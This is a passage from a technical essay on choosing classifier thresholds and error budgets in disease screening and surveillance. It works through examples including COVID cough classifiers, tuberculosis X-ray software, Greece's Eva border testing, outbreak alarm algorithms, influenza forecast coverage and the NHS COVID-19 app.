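In the running example, a rise in prevalence from 10% to 20% gives each ill person a weight of 2 and each healthy person a weight of 0.89. The 20 misses count as 40 and the 3,600 healthy people ruled out count as 3,200, so the weighted false-omission rate is 40/3,240, or 1.23%. If a lower cut-off would have missed 10 people in the old sample and ruled out 2,700 healthy ones, its weighted rate would be 20/2,420, or 0.83%, which is within the limit. However, the hospital would then send 76% of patients for testing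 instead of 68%.

The hard part is knowing the current prevalence. One cheap estimate comes from the share of patients the classifier flags, because

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With 67.6% flagged, the estimated prevalence is 0.076/0.38, or 20%. But dividing by 0.38 magnifies chance variation in the share flagged. If the 67.6% comes from 1,000 patients, the 95% interval for prevalence runs from about 12% to 28%, and the false-omission rate could be from 0.7% to 1.9%. Testing 1,000 patients at random would narrow the interval for prevalence to about 17.5–22.5%, enough to show that the false-omission rate is over the hospital's 1% limit. If the hospital can't test that many, it can set the threshold for the highest prevalence it considers plausible.

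When prevalence falls, the same arithmetic permits a less cautious threshold. At 2% prevalence, a 1% limit on the false-omission rate would let this classifier miss almost a fifth of ill people. In the lung-cancer audit by Li and colleagues, adjusting scores to a lower death rate let the system clear 39% of the patients who died. A hospital that reweights should therefore keep a separate limit on the miss rate.

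### When the patients change

Reweighting by prevalence changes the proportions of infected and uninfected people, but it assumes that each group has the same characteristics as before. A new variant can cause different symptoms, and vaccination can make infections milder. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) uses 65% as the share of infected people who have symptoms. At that share, a rule that tests everyone with symptoms and no one else misses 35% of infections. If vaccination lowered the share to 45%, the rule would miss 55%, and reweighting old cases by prevalence would not reveal the change. The hospital would need data from recent patients with confirmed infections.

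Changes in symptoms among uninfected people affect the number of needless tests but not the rule's miss rate. If a wave of ordinary colds raises the share of uninfected people with symptoms from 10% to 30%, the number of needless tests triples while the miss rate stays at 35%.

The mix of people who come forward can also change, for example when a health service starts testing people without symptoms. Reweighting can sometimes correct for this if the records include the characteristic that changed and the disease still looks the same within each group. Coppock and colleagues' study shows how much difference it can make.

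By July 2022, researchers had found 93 papers reporting that software could detect COVID-19 from coughs, speech or breathing, and 44 of these reported performance above 0.90. For their own study, part of the UK government's pandemic response, they collected recordings from 67,842 volunteers with PCR results, 23,514 of them positive. Their best classifier had an AUROC of 0.846.

Many of the volunteers came from the national testing programme, where most people had taken a test because they had symptoms. Symptoms and infection were therefore much more strongly correlated among the volunteers (0.66) than they would be in a random sample of the population (0.15). A model could do well just by detecting a cough that the person already knew they had.

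Coppock and colleagues tested this by matching infected and uninfected people on age, gender and symptoms. The AUROC fell to 0.619. Some of the remaining predictive power may have come from unreported symptoms or differences in where people made the recordings, which would also be shortcut learning.

They also resampled the data to imitate the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people:

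| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Audio only | 0.733 |
| Reported symptoms, age and gender | 0.757 |
| All of these | 0.787 |

A short questionnaire did slightly better than the audio. Adding audio to the questionnaire gave a small gain that is unlikely to be chance, so the paper's title is slightly overstated. But when Coppock and colleagues converted accuracy into infections prevented, neither the questionnaire alone nor the combination was better in all circumstances. On a separate set of recordings from other researchers, symptoms outperformed audio by a wider margin.

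Their conversion also shows how an epidemic changes the risk that is worth acting on. Suppose an infected person would infect R others but infects nobody if told to isolate. Isolation costs as much as ε infections, where ε here stands for a cost and not a risk budget. A false all-clear leads to δ extra infections because the person takes less care. Rearranging their formula, isolation is worthwhile when

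probability of infection > ε / (R + δ).

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0, the threshold is 2% when R is 1 and 1.3% when R is 1.5. A growing epidemic therefore justifies more caution while also raising everyone's risk. The cost ε affects the threshold even more. Coppock and colleagues also tried ε = 0.2, which makes both thresholds ten times as high.

### Which X-rays lead to a sputum test

Tuberculosis programmes use X-ray software on a large scale to decide who gets a sputum test. WHO (2021) conditionally recommends such software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over, both for screening and for triage (sorting people who already have symptoms). It rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

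The guideline leaves the threshold open, but WHO has published performance targets. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Software with CE Mark for Chest X-ray Interpretation* reports that the 2021 minimum for this software was 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) describes three kinds of test. The first is accurate enough to be the only step before a diagnostic test. The second has high sensitivity and is used with another screening test. The third has only moderate sensitivity but high specificity, and is meant for places that existing tools can't reach. According to Sung and colleagues, the new minimum for a high-sensitivity test is 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity.

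A sensitivity target of 90% sets a 10% budget for the miss rate, and the specificity target limits how many needless tests a programme has to pay for. If 1% of 10,000 people have tuberculosis, a test that just meets the targets of 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity finds 90 of the 100 cases, and 4,050 people have a sputum test, or 45 for each case found. With a specificity of 70%, it would be 34 for each case found.

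It is unclear whether the Ugandan programme met the sensitivity target at a threshold of 0.1, because the estimate depends heavily on the assumption about untested people. Specificity was about 84%, far above the minimum.

Sung and colleagues also looked for separate thresholds by age and sex. Men had positive results about four times as often as women. Older people had tuberculosis about as often as younger people but were nearly three times as likely to have an abnormal X-ray, probably because of other lung conditions. The same score therefore means a different risk in each group:

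| Group | Score at which 2% test positive | Score at which 1% test positive |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The 2% column applies to a programme willing to do up to 50 tests to find one more case. Using these four thresholds instead of a single one raised the estimated sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. The gain is small and only just statistically significant, but age and sex take almost no effort to record.

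Score thresholds set at the same risk in each group give different miss rates. Among tested people, about a third of the positive results in women came from scores below 0.9, as did about a third of those in people aged 40 and over. A threshold of 0.89 would therefore miss roughly a third of the known cases in older women, while 0.47 would miss about one in eight in younger men. A programme that set a budget for the miss rate in each group would need a much lower threshold for older women, and would need more tests for each case it found among them.

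The table also shows how much a threshold can depend on prevalence. If tuberculosis became twice as common but looked the same on X-rays, a score that now means a 1% risk would mean about 2%. To keep testing everyone with a risk above 2%, a programme would have to switch from the threshold in the middle column to the one in the right-hand column. For younger men, the threshold would fall from 0.47 to 0.11.

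### Why a threshold doesn't travel

Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, compared 12 products on X-rays of 774 South Africans, a third of whom (258) had confirmed tuberculosis. The AUROC ranged from below 0.8 to about 0.9, and suitable thresholds varied notably between products and between versions of the same product. The proportion with tuberculosis was far higher than in any real screening programme. This doesn't distort sensitivity or specificity, but calculating a false-omission rate from such data requires reweighting it first.

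The threshold needed for a given sensitivity also varies by location. Sung and colleagues report that 90% sensitivity required a threshold of 0.18 in the South African analysis, whereas in Uganda even a threshold of 0.1 achieved it only under the more favourable assumptions. Some of this difference probably comes from how the two studies treated people without a sputum result.

The Stop TB Partnership, an international body that supports tuberculosis programmes, warns that a score of 30 from one product does not mean the same risk as a score of 30 from another. It adds that performance varies in groups such as older people and people with HIV, depending on the data used to develop each product. In *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021), most products did significantly worse in people who had had tuberculosis before, and the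 performance of some depended on the X-ray equipment. Adjusting for HIV is hard in practice. Sung and colleagues could not set a separate threshold for people with HIV because they didn't know the HIV status of 45% of the people they screened.

Each new software version needs checking, and independent checks lag behind releases. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) knew of no earlier independent comparison when they tested successive versions of one WHO-recommended product in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*. A programme that installs an update without checking the threshold may change its miss rate without noticing.

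WHO proposes choosing the threshold through a local study and offers a toolkit for this, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. The Stop TB Partnership lists this as the most comprehensive of four strategies, the simplest of which is to "set and forget". *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* (2023) notes that some sites lack the money and data for such a study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a more practical method, developed during screening in Tondo, a part of Manila where tuberculosis is common.

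Any method that adjusts the threshold as results come in can run into verification bias, because a programme that tests only people who score above 0.5 gets no results for those below. In Uganda, 55 of the 382 positive results came from people who scored between 0.1 and 0.49, and the programme found them only because it had lowered its threshold from 0.5. A programme could also look for such cases by testing a random sample of people below the threshold, without lowering it for everyone.

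### Greece's border tests

When Greece reopened to travellers in the summer of 2020, it could test only about 17% of arrivals. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* describes Eva, the system that Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built with the Greek government to choose whom to test. Eva ran at 40 points of entry from 6 August to 30 October 2020, and in August and September it allocated about 5,400 tests a day.

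Travellers filled in a form at least a day before arrival, giving their country and region of origin, age group and gender. Eva grouped them into types, mostly by country, and estimated the current prevalence in each type from the previous two weeks of test results. Older results were of little use because prevalence changed too quickly.

With a typical prevalence of about 0.2%, many types had only a handful of positive results or none. Eva therefore pulled each estimate towards the average:

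estimate = (S × average prevalence + n × share positive in this type) / (S + n),

where n is the number of recent tests for the type and S controls how strongly the average counts. Suppose S is 400 and the average is 0.2%. A country with 1 positive result in 100 tests gets an estimate of 0.36%, not 1%. A country with 100 positives in 10,000 tests gets 0.97%, because it has enough data of its own.

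Bastani and colleagues chose this simple formula partly because officials had to trust it. When they added one invented positive case from one country to the data for a more complex machine-learning model, its estimates for other countries changed by between −81% and +504%.

Eva gave most tests to the types with the highest estimated prevalence, but it reserved some for types whose prevalence was uncertain. Without these exploration tests, it would soon have had no recent data on moderate-risk countries and would not have detected a sudden outbreak in one of them. Some officials thought the exploration tests were wasteful until they saw how wide the confidence intervals were.

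Laboratories took 24 to 48 hours to return results. Until the first results came back, a standard algorithm would have kept allocating tests to travelers from a country whose infection rate was uncertain, possibly thousands more than needed. Eva instead lowered its uncertainty estimate for a type of traveler as soon as it allocated a test, in anticipation of the result.

In the peak season, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. After the peak, it found 1.36 times as many. In the peak season, it also found about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many as choosing travellers by their country's published cases, deaths or test positivity would have. The results for the other policies are calculated, because Greece did not run them alongside Eva.

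Eva had no budget for misses, and its results show that even a well-designed system can be far from meeting one. Testing 16.7% of arrivals at random would find about 16.7% of infected travellers. Eva found 1.85 times as many, or about 31%, so about seven in ten infected travellers would still have entered the country untested. But at a prevalence of 0.2%, the false-omission rate (the share of untested travellers who were infected) would have been only about 0.17%.

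### When the laboratory is full

The methods for controlling misses mostly rely on additional testing as the safe fallback action. Baharav and colleagues note that testing every patient can be prohibitively expensive, but their algorithm, SCOUT, puts no ceiling on how many tests it may order in a day. A laboratory does have a ceiling. If N patients arrive each week and it can process C tests, the classifier's advice is feasible only when

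N × [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)] ≤ C.

Suppose the hospital in the running example sees 1,000 patients a week and its laboratory can do 700 tests. At 10% prevalence, the classifier flags 638 patients for testing. Then a surge brings 2,000 patients a week with a prevalence of 20%, and the classifier flags 1,352. If staff test flagged patients in order of arrival until the tests run out, they find about 203 of the 400 ill people. The classifier's miss rate is still 2%, but 49% of ill people go without a timely diagnosis.

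Putting the other 652 people in a queue doesn't solve the problem. After a four-week surge, the backlog would take nearly four weeks to clear, and results that late are of little use for an infection that spreads in days.

Lowering the threshold to correct for the higher prevalence would reduce the number of ill people the hospital finds. The threshold that brought the false-omission rate down to 0.83% has a sensitivity of 99% and flags 1,516 people a week. If the hospital gave out 700 tests in order of arrival, more of them would go to healthy people, and it would find only about 183 ill people, 20 fewer than before.

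The hospital would do better to raise the cut-off until the classifier flags only 700 people, or to test the highest scorers first. If that cut-off has a sensitivity of 85%, the hospital finds 340 of the 400 ill people and misses 15%. This miss rate is far over a 2% budget, but no threshold for this classifier can meet the budget with 700 tests. The hospital should report the 15% miss rate and decide what to do for the people it can't test, such as asking them to isolate or to come back if they get worse.

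Testing capacity can rarely be expanded at short notice. In Greece, new laboratory equipment would have taken three to six months to arrive, so the government signed up 32 existing laboratories before the season and could not easily change these arrangements later. *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding* reports that in Columbus, Ohio, several waves of infection outpaced the city's efforts to find new cases.

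Group testing, which Greece also used, saves tests mainly when disease is rare. A laboratory mixes several samples, tests the mixture, and tests each sample separately only if the mixture is positive. With groups of five and a prevalence of 0.2%, this takes about 0.21 tests per person. Among the people the classifier flags during the surge, 29% are ill, and group testing takes about 1.02 tests per person, slightly more than testing everyone separately.

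The hospital should work out in advance how many patients its laboratory can handle, and at what prevalence, and agree on who gets tested first when demand exceeds that capacity. It should reserve some tests for a random sample of the people the classifier rules out. Old error rates are least reliable during a surge, when prevalence and the mix of patients change fastest, so the hospital should keep these tests even though it will be tempting to cancel them first.

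## Setting surveillance alarms and intervention triggers

Health agencies also use decision rules for whole populations. A surveillance system tracks data such as confirmed infections, emergency visits or the amount of virus in wastewater, and recommends no action, further investigation or an intervention.

A surveillance system can make two kinds of error. It can raise an alarm when there is no outbreak, and an agency can budget for a certain number of these false alarms per year. It can also be late to detect a real outbreak. The detection delay is the time from the start of the outbreak to the first alarm, and if the outbreak ends before any alarm, the system has missed it.

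An agency can rarely put a firm limit on the share of outbreaks its system misses, because outbreaks are too rare. It would need at least 299 outbreaks, all of them detected, to show with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1%. A region with two outbreaks of a disease per year would need 150 years of records. *Lean back and wait for the alarm?* tested six algorithms on hospital infections, and five of them detected all seven sporadic outbreaks. At the same confidence level, detecting all seven is still compatible with a miss rate of up to 35%. Records also leave out outbreaks that nobody noticed, so researchers mostly test algorithms on simulated outbreaks.

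### How the Farrington method raises an alarm

Farrington and colleagues published their method in 1996, and Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, describe the improved version that Public Health England used for weekly infection reports. For each disease, it works as follows:

1. It takes the weekly counts from recent years, usually five.
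2. It fits a model in which the logarithm of the expected count depends on a long-term trend and the time of year.
3. It gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that an old outbreak doesn't hide a new one.
4. It estimates how widely counts scatter around their expected values.
5. From the expected count and the scatter, it calculates an upper limit that ordinary weeks should rarely reach.
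6. It raises an alarm if the exceedance score is 1 or more, where

exceedance score = (observed count − expected count) / (upper limit − expected count).

Suppose the model predicts 20 cases this week and the variance of the counts is twice their mean. With a 1% false-alarm setting, the upper limit is 37. A count of 33 scores 13/17, or 0.76, and raises no alarm, while a count of 41 scores 1.24 and raises one.

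The limit depends heavily on the estimate of scatter. If the agency assumed that cases occur independently, the variance would equal the mean and the limit would be only 31. About 6% of ordinary weeks would then reach it, six times as many as intended.

### Budgeting for false alarms

An agency that tests 500 weekly series at a 1% false-alarm rate should expect about five false alarms a week, or 260 a year, even if there are no outbreaks. A hospital monitoring one classifier can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but an agency with hundreds of series has to accept regular false alarms and decide how many its staff can investigate.

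A smaller budget means a longer delay. In the example above, suppose an outbreak adds an average of 20 cases a week:

| False-alarm rate per test | False alarms per year, 500 series | Upper limit | Chance of an alarm each outbreak week | Average wait for the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 260 | 37 | 66% | 1.5 weeks |
| 0.2% | 52 | 42 | 40% | 2.5 weeks |
| 0.01% | 2.6 | 50 | 11% | 9 weeks |

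The last row uses the Bonferroni correction (5% divided by 500). It would nearly eliminate false alarms, but a nine-week wait would make the system useless for most outbreaks. The middle row, with one false alarm a week, is probably a better choice if staff have time to check it.

Public Health England analysed more than 12,000 series every day. In Noufaily and colleagues' simulations, the improved Farrington method raised alarms on 1.9% of days without a short outbreak. At that rate, 12,000 series would produce about 230 false alarms a day. The agency therefore used alarms only as a first step, and staff assessed the risk before acting on only some of them.

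The number of false alarms also depends on which diseases an agency monitors. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* examines 959 real disease series and finds that the false-alarm rate rises substantially with the usual number of cases. But the rarest diseases still produced the most false alarms in total, because so many of the diseases were that rare.

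### How well the algorithms detect outbreaks

Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, tested 21 algorithms on simulated weekly counts with outbreaks of many sizes. The last column here converts their false-alarm rates into numbers for an agency with 500 series:

| Algorithm | False-alarm rate | Outbreaks detected | Detected in the first week | False alarms per week, 500 series |
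|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43% | 34% | 5 |
| Original Farrington | 2.3% | 57% | 46% | 12 |
| Seasonal Poisson regression | 3.3% | 68% | 57% | 17 |
| Bayes 3 | 11.1% | 83% | 72% | 56 |
| CUSUM with regression | 44.2% | 84% | 74% | 221 |

The improved Farrington method missed more than half of the simulated outbreaks, but many of these were small, and a different mix of sizes would give a different figure. The table is better evidence of how many more false alarms come with extra detection. Going from Bayes 3 to the CUSUM method, which adds up small excesses over several weeks, quadruples the false alarms and finds hardly any more outbreaks.

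All 21 algorithms had a negative predictive value above 94%, but this was easy to achieve because only 6.2% of all weeks were outbreak weeks. A system that never raised an alarm would have scored 93.8%.

Algorithms are easier to compare when they all have the same false-alarm budget. In *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) added 310 simulated outbreaks to real counts from Seattle and fixed the alert rate of six algorithms at 1%. *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms* compares three algorithms whose false-alarm rates did not differ significantly. Of these, a moving-percentile method detected 70% of outbreak signals with an average delay of 1.7 days, while an exponentially weighted average detected 56% with an average delay of 2.4 days. A better algorithm can therefore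 sometimes reduce both misses and delay without raising more false alarms.

More often, the agency has to choose between earlier detection and fewer false alarms. Noufaily and colleagues found that RAMMIE, a method that Public Health England designed for daily data, typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than the improved Farrington method. But it also raised alarms on 4.7% of days without a short outbreak, compared with 1.9% for the Farrington method. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers adapted the Farrington method to daily use by feeding it seven-day totals, which dilute a sudden rise. Some of RAMMIE's false alarms may also have been responses to seasonal epidemics, which the study did not count as outbreaks to detect.

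Simulations can also make a method look better than it is. In the hospital study, algorithms raised too many false alarms in 9 of 42 tests on infections that were always present, and six of those nine tests used the Farrington method. An agency should therefore run a candidate algorithm on several years of its own counts before relying on a published false-alarm rate.

### Why quiet weeks say little about a surge

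The guarantees for individual patients rely on exchangeability, but weekly counts are not exchangeable. If they were, the week after 99 recorded weeks would have a 1 in 100 chance of having the highest count so far, but in a growing epidemic this is very likely.

Reporting delays can also prevent an alarm. Suppose 37 people fall ill this week, enough for an alarm in the earlier example, but laboratories report only 70% of cases by the deadline. The system counts 26 cases and raises no alarm, because it compares an incomplete count with complete ones from past years. The Farrington method avoids this mismatch by counting cases by the date of the report instead of the date of illness. But this lengthens the delay, and a laboratory that clears a backlog can set off a false alarm.

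Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, does not need exchangeability. It produces a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next count, and adjusts the width after each result:

next miss level = current miss level + γ × (long-run target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the count fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A higher miss level gives a narrower interval. Whatever process generates the data, the share of misses approaches the target over a long period.

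The argument uses no probability theory. Every miss lowers the miss level, and if the level falls below zero, the method makes the interval infinitely wide, so the next count cannot fall outside it. Suppose the target and starting level are both 10% and γ is 0.05. Then, however long the method runs, the number of misses can exceed 10% of the number of weeks by at most three.

But those misses can all come during a surge. Each week without a miss raises the level by half a percentage point, so after 30 quiet weeks it could reach 25%. If a surge begins then, the intervals are narrower than they were when the method started. Each miss lowers the level by 4.5 points, so the method could miss six surge weeks in a row before the interval became infinite. If it got the other 46 weeks of the year right, its coverage (the share of counts inside the interval) would be 88%, close to the 90% target,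 even if a hospital ran out of beds during the six weeks it missed.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods and does not require users to know in advance how fast the data will change. Turning these into bounds on coverage requires assuming that coverage varies smoothly with the miss level. Even then, the bounds do not guarantee 90% coverage in a particular week.

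Adaptive methods are also risky for setting alarm limits. If an agency treated each alarm as a miss, a long outbreak would push the limit up until the alarms stopped. The method would keep the overall alarm rate near its target by treating the outbreak as normal.

### How often forecasts contain the actual count

Influenza forecasts show how far average coverage can differ from coverage in a surge. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) combines forecasts from about 30 teams into one, called the FluSight ensemble, which predicts hospital admissions for the current week and up to three weeks ahead. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, measured how often its 95% intervals contained the number of admissions that hospitals eventually reported:

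| Season | National forecasts | State and territory forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| 2023–24 | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| 2024–25 | 91.7% | 91.4% |

The last two seasons come close to 95%. But *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* gives the lowest coverage across states and territories in any single week, and those figures are much worse:

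| Season | Worst week, forecasting 1 week ahead | Worst week, forecasting 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 75% | 62% |
| 2022–23 | 29% | 15% |

In the worst week of November 2022, hospital admissions fell outside the ensemble forecast's 95% prediction interval in about seven in ten states and territories. Influenza had arrived unusually early that season, and the ensemble did worst when admissions were changing quickly. The forecasts failed in many places at once, so states could not count on their neighbours having spare beds.

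*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports that 90% prediction intervals often contained close to 90% of observed values across diseases, including COVID-19. Coverage was usually higher for influenza, but it dropped in mid-November when admissions rose earlier than expected.

Frutos and colleagues tried giving more weight to the teams that had forecast best in the previous two, four or six weeks. In all three seasons, the weighting brought the coverage of state forecasts closer to 95%. But no version was consistently best, and one that improved national forecasts in the first two seasons made them worse in the third. Frutos and colleagues suggest that the simple median may be the better choice until a weighted version proves reliable.

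A hospital that opens extra beds when the top of a 95% forecast interval exceeds its capacity should not assume the interval will be right 95% of the time, because forecast errors are larger when admissions rise quickly. It can check how often the interval contained the actual number of admissions in past weeks of rapid growth, and set its trigger low enough to allow for the larger errors in those weeks.

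### The exposure threshold in the NHS COVID-19 app

An intervention can also start automatically when a score passes a threshold. The NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales used Bluetooth to estimate how close two phones had been and for how long. If one user tested positive, the app sent an instruction to isolate to contacts whose risk score passed the threshold.

Briers, Charalambides and Holmes (2020), in *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app*, explain how the designers chose the threshold for an early version. The score for each contact was

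minutes together × distance factor × infectiousness factor.

The distance factor was 1 up to one metre and then fell with the square of the distance, to 0.25 at two metres. The infectiousness factor was close to 1 on the day symptoms began and 0.487 three days later. Official guidance defined a risky contact as 15 minutes at two metres, so the designers set the threshold at the score for such a contact three days after symptoms began, which was 15 × 0.25 × 0.487 = 1.83.

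The threshold therefore came from a rule of thumb, and nobody had weighed missed infections against unneeded isolation. It also covered much briefer contacts than the guidance suggests. On the day symptoms began, less than two minutes at one metre would have been enough to meet it.

Briers and colleagues proposed converting the score into a probability of infection and notifying people above a chosen probability. This would have made the trade-off explicit. With a threshold of 2%, for example, the app could ask up to 49 uninfected people to isolate for each infected one among contacts whose probability was right at the threshold. They left measuring the false-positive rate for later work.

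The app launched nationally in September 2020 with a revised design. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that an October update lowered the threshold and led to 2.9 times as many notifications per positive user. The estimated share of cases prevented rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8, so the extra notifications seem to have been almost as useful as the earlier ones. But the update also improved the risk scoring, which may account for some of the gain.

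### What the threshold cost

*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant, Ferretti et al., 2021) estimated that the app sent about 1.7 million notifications by the end of 2020 and that 6% of the people notified later reported a positive test. Because many infected people never took a test, national infections were 1.5 to 3 times reported cases. If the same was true of app users, 9% to 18% of those notified had the virus, and at least 1.4 million notifications would have gone to uninfected people.

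Wymant and colleagues estimate that the app prevented 284,000 cases by one method and 594,000 by another, or one case for every three to six notifications. Kendall and colleagues estimate that it prevented about 1 million cases and 9,600 deaths over its first year, from 7 million notifications. Their range for cases is 450,000 to 1.4 million, largely because nobody knows how many people isolated. The number of workdays lost is also uncertain, since people who ignored a notification lost none.

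To judge whether the threshold was in the right place, the agency needs to know the risk of a contact who only just reached it, which these averages don't show. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023) provide the data for April 2021 to February 2022 in *Digital measurement of SARS-CoV-2 transmission risk from 7 million contacts*. They rescaled the score so that 15 minutes at two metres equalled 1, which put the app's threshold at 1.11. Each unit of score added 0.3 percentage points to the chance of catching the virus and reporting a positive test.

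A single brief exposure at the threshold therefore carried a risk of about 0.33%. If true infections were two to three times reported ones, the risk of infection was between 0.7% and 1%. Under the formula from Coppock and colleagues' cough study, isolation becomes worthwhile at a risk of 1.3 to 2% if its burden is equivalent to 0.02 infections. On that assumption, the app sent some people requests to isolate when the expected benefit was too small. If the burden were half as large, the same threshold would have been about right.

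Ferretti and colleagues found that a contact's duration predicted transmission better than its average risk score per hour. The median notified contact lasted about 40 minutes, but 82% of detected transmissions came from contacts longer than an hour. A one-hour cut-off would have spared more than half of the people notified, but the risk budget would have had to allow for missing 18% of the transmissions that the app detected. The true miss rate would be higher, because the app sent no data on contacts below its threshold.

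Ferretti and colleagues calculate that asking medium-risk contacts to take a PCR test instead of isolating could have cut social and economic costs by 30 to 50% with a similar effect on the epidemic. This milder intervention could still have covered shorter contacts. It applies "additional testing" to a population and requires enough laboratory capacity.

### When the intervention changes the data

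If a trigger works, people avoid infection and the predicted surge may never arrive, so the alarm can look false. An agency that counted it as an error and raised the threshold would be making the system less sensitive because it had worked.

People also respond to the trigger itself. In July 2021, during what newspapers called the "pingdemic", manual tracing and the app together produced more than 1.5 million isolation requests a week. The number of phones with contact tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million in late June to 10.6 million in late September. Kendall and colleagues suggest that the notifications may have caused some of this fall. They also suspect that some people deleted the app after being notified but before testing positive, which would have made notifications look less accurate than they were.

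On 2 August 2021, the government tried to limit unneeded isolation by changing the app to notify contacts from the previous two days, instead of five, when someone without symptoms tested positive. Leng, Hill and colleagues (2022) modelled the trade-off in *The effect of notification window length on the epidemiological impact*. If everyone used the app and isolated when told to, the five-day window would reduce transmission by 52% and the two-day window by 32%. The shorter window would reduce transmission more only if the longer one made more than four in ten active users stop using the app. The app data tentatively suggest that the change had little effect on people's willingness to use it, but this is hard to tell because use was already falling.

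Testing policy changed the data too. Until spring 2021, people without symptoms could not get a free PCR test just because the app had notified them. In late April, the app began recommending a test after a notification. The share of notified people reporting a positive result could then rise even if their risk of infection had not changed, so an agency could not use that share alone to decide whether to move the threshold.

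To separate these effects, an agency needs some data that its intervention does not distort, such as a survey that tests random households. Kendall and colleagues used England's survey to compare notified app users with the general population. The agency can also change a threshold in some randomly chosen areas first and compare them with the rest. The app's October update allowed only an accidental before-and-after comparison, while local restrictions and a national lockdown were also changing the course of the epidemic.

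## Putting the classifier into practice

A risk budget limits the errors in a classifier's advice, but what happens to patients depends on what staff do with that advice. A doctor may skip a test the classifier recommends, order one it advises against, or trust a "no action" so completely that they overlook signs of illness. The miss rate of the care as a whole is

(1 − m) × (1 − a) + m × (1 − b),

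where m is the classifier's miss rate, a is the share of ill people it flags who then get the test, and b is the share of ill people it rules out who get the test anyway.

In the running example, the classifier's own miss rate, m, is 2%, so it flags 980 of every 1,000 ill people and rules out 20. Suppose doctors test 95% of the ill people it flags and 10% of those it rules out. Then 49 flagged people and 18 ruled-out people go undiagnosed, and the overall miss rate is 6.7%, more than three times m. To keep the overall rate below 3%, doctors would have to test about 98.8% of the ill people the classifier flags.

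Trusting the classifier too much does less damage here. If doctors stopped testing anyone it ruled out, they would miss only the 2 cases they would otherwise have found. Too much trust would matter far more with the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of cases at the threshold its critics studied. Doctors can also make a classifier pointless, without harming anyone, by testing everyone it rules out.

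### When reviewers shorten a guaranteed list

Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-Generated Guidance*, used conformal risk control to list possible findings for each chest X-ray. A language model wrote arguments for and against each finding, and language models acting as reviewers in place of doctors made the final decisions. The experiment can therefore show how review undoes the guarantee from conformal risk control, but not how often this would happen with real doctors.

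The budget allowed the list to leave out, on average, up to 45% of the findings present on an image. That is very loose, but stricter budgets made the lists unwieldy. At 10 to 15%, the average list contained 11.6 of the 14 possible findings. Banerjee and colleagues set the threshold using 202 X-rays. On 500 new ones, the lists left out an average of 43% of the findings, which was within the budget.

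The reviewers could strike findings off a list but not add any, so they could only increase misses. Before review, the lists contained 65.0% of the findings in the 500 images. This is higher than 57% because it counts every finding equally, whereas the budget counts every image equally. After review, the lists contained between 55.6% and 62.6% of the findings, depending on the model and on whether it saw the written arguments.

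The published figures imply that reviewers also removed between 12 and 26 false findings for each real finding they threw out. Someone who considers a miss as bad as 49 false alarms would have preferred the unreviewed lists.

The results were worst for collapsed lungs. The lists included 8 of the 9 cases, but both reviewers who saw the written arguments rejected all eight. The lists also suggested a collapsed lung on about 300 images that didn't show one. The people who have to act on a warning can easily dismiss it if it is wrong 97% of the time, so a low miss rate may not help in practice when it comes with so many false alarms.

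The same data show why software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist needs a separate limit for that decision. "No finding" was one of the 14 labels, and it appeared on the lists for about 435 of the 500 images, of which about 410 did have a finding. The 45% budget permits this because it counts only what the lists leave out. If a hospital let such software sign off X-rays on its own, nobody would review those images and correct the mistakes.

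### Advice in the emergency department

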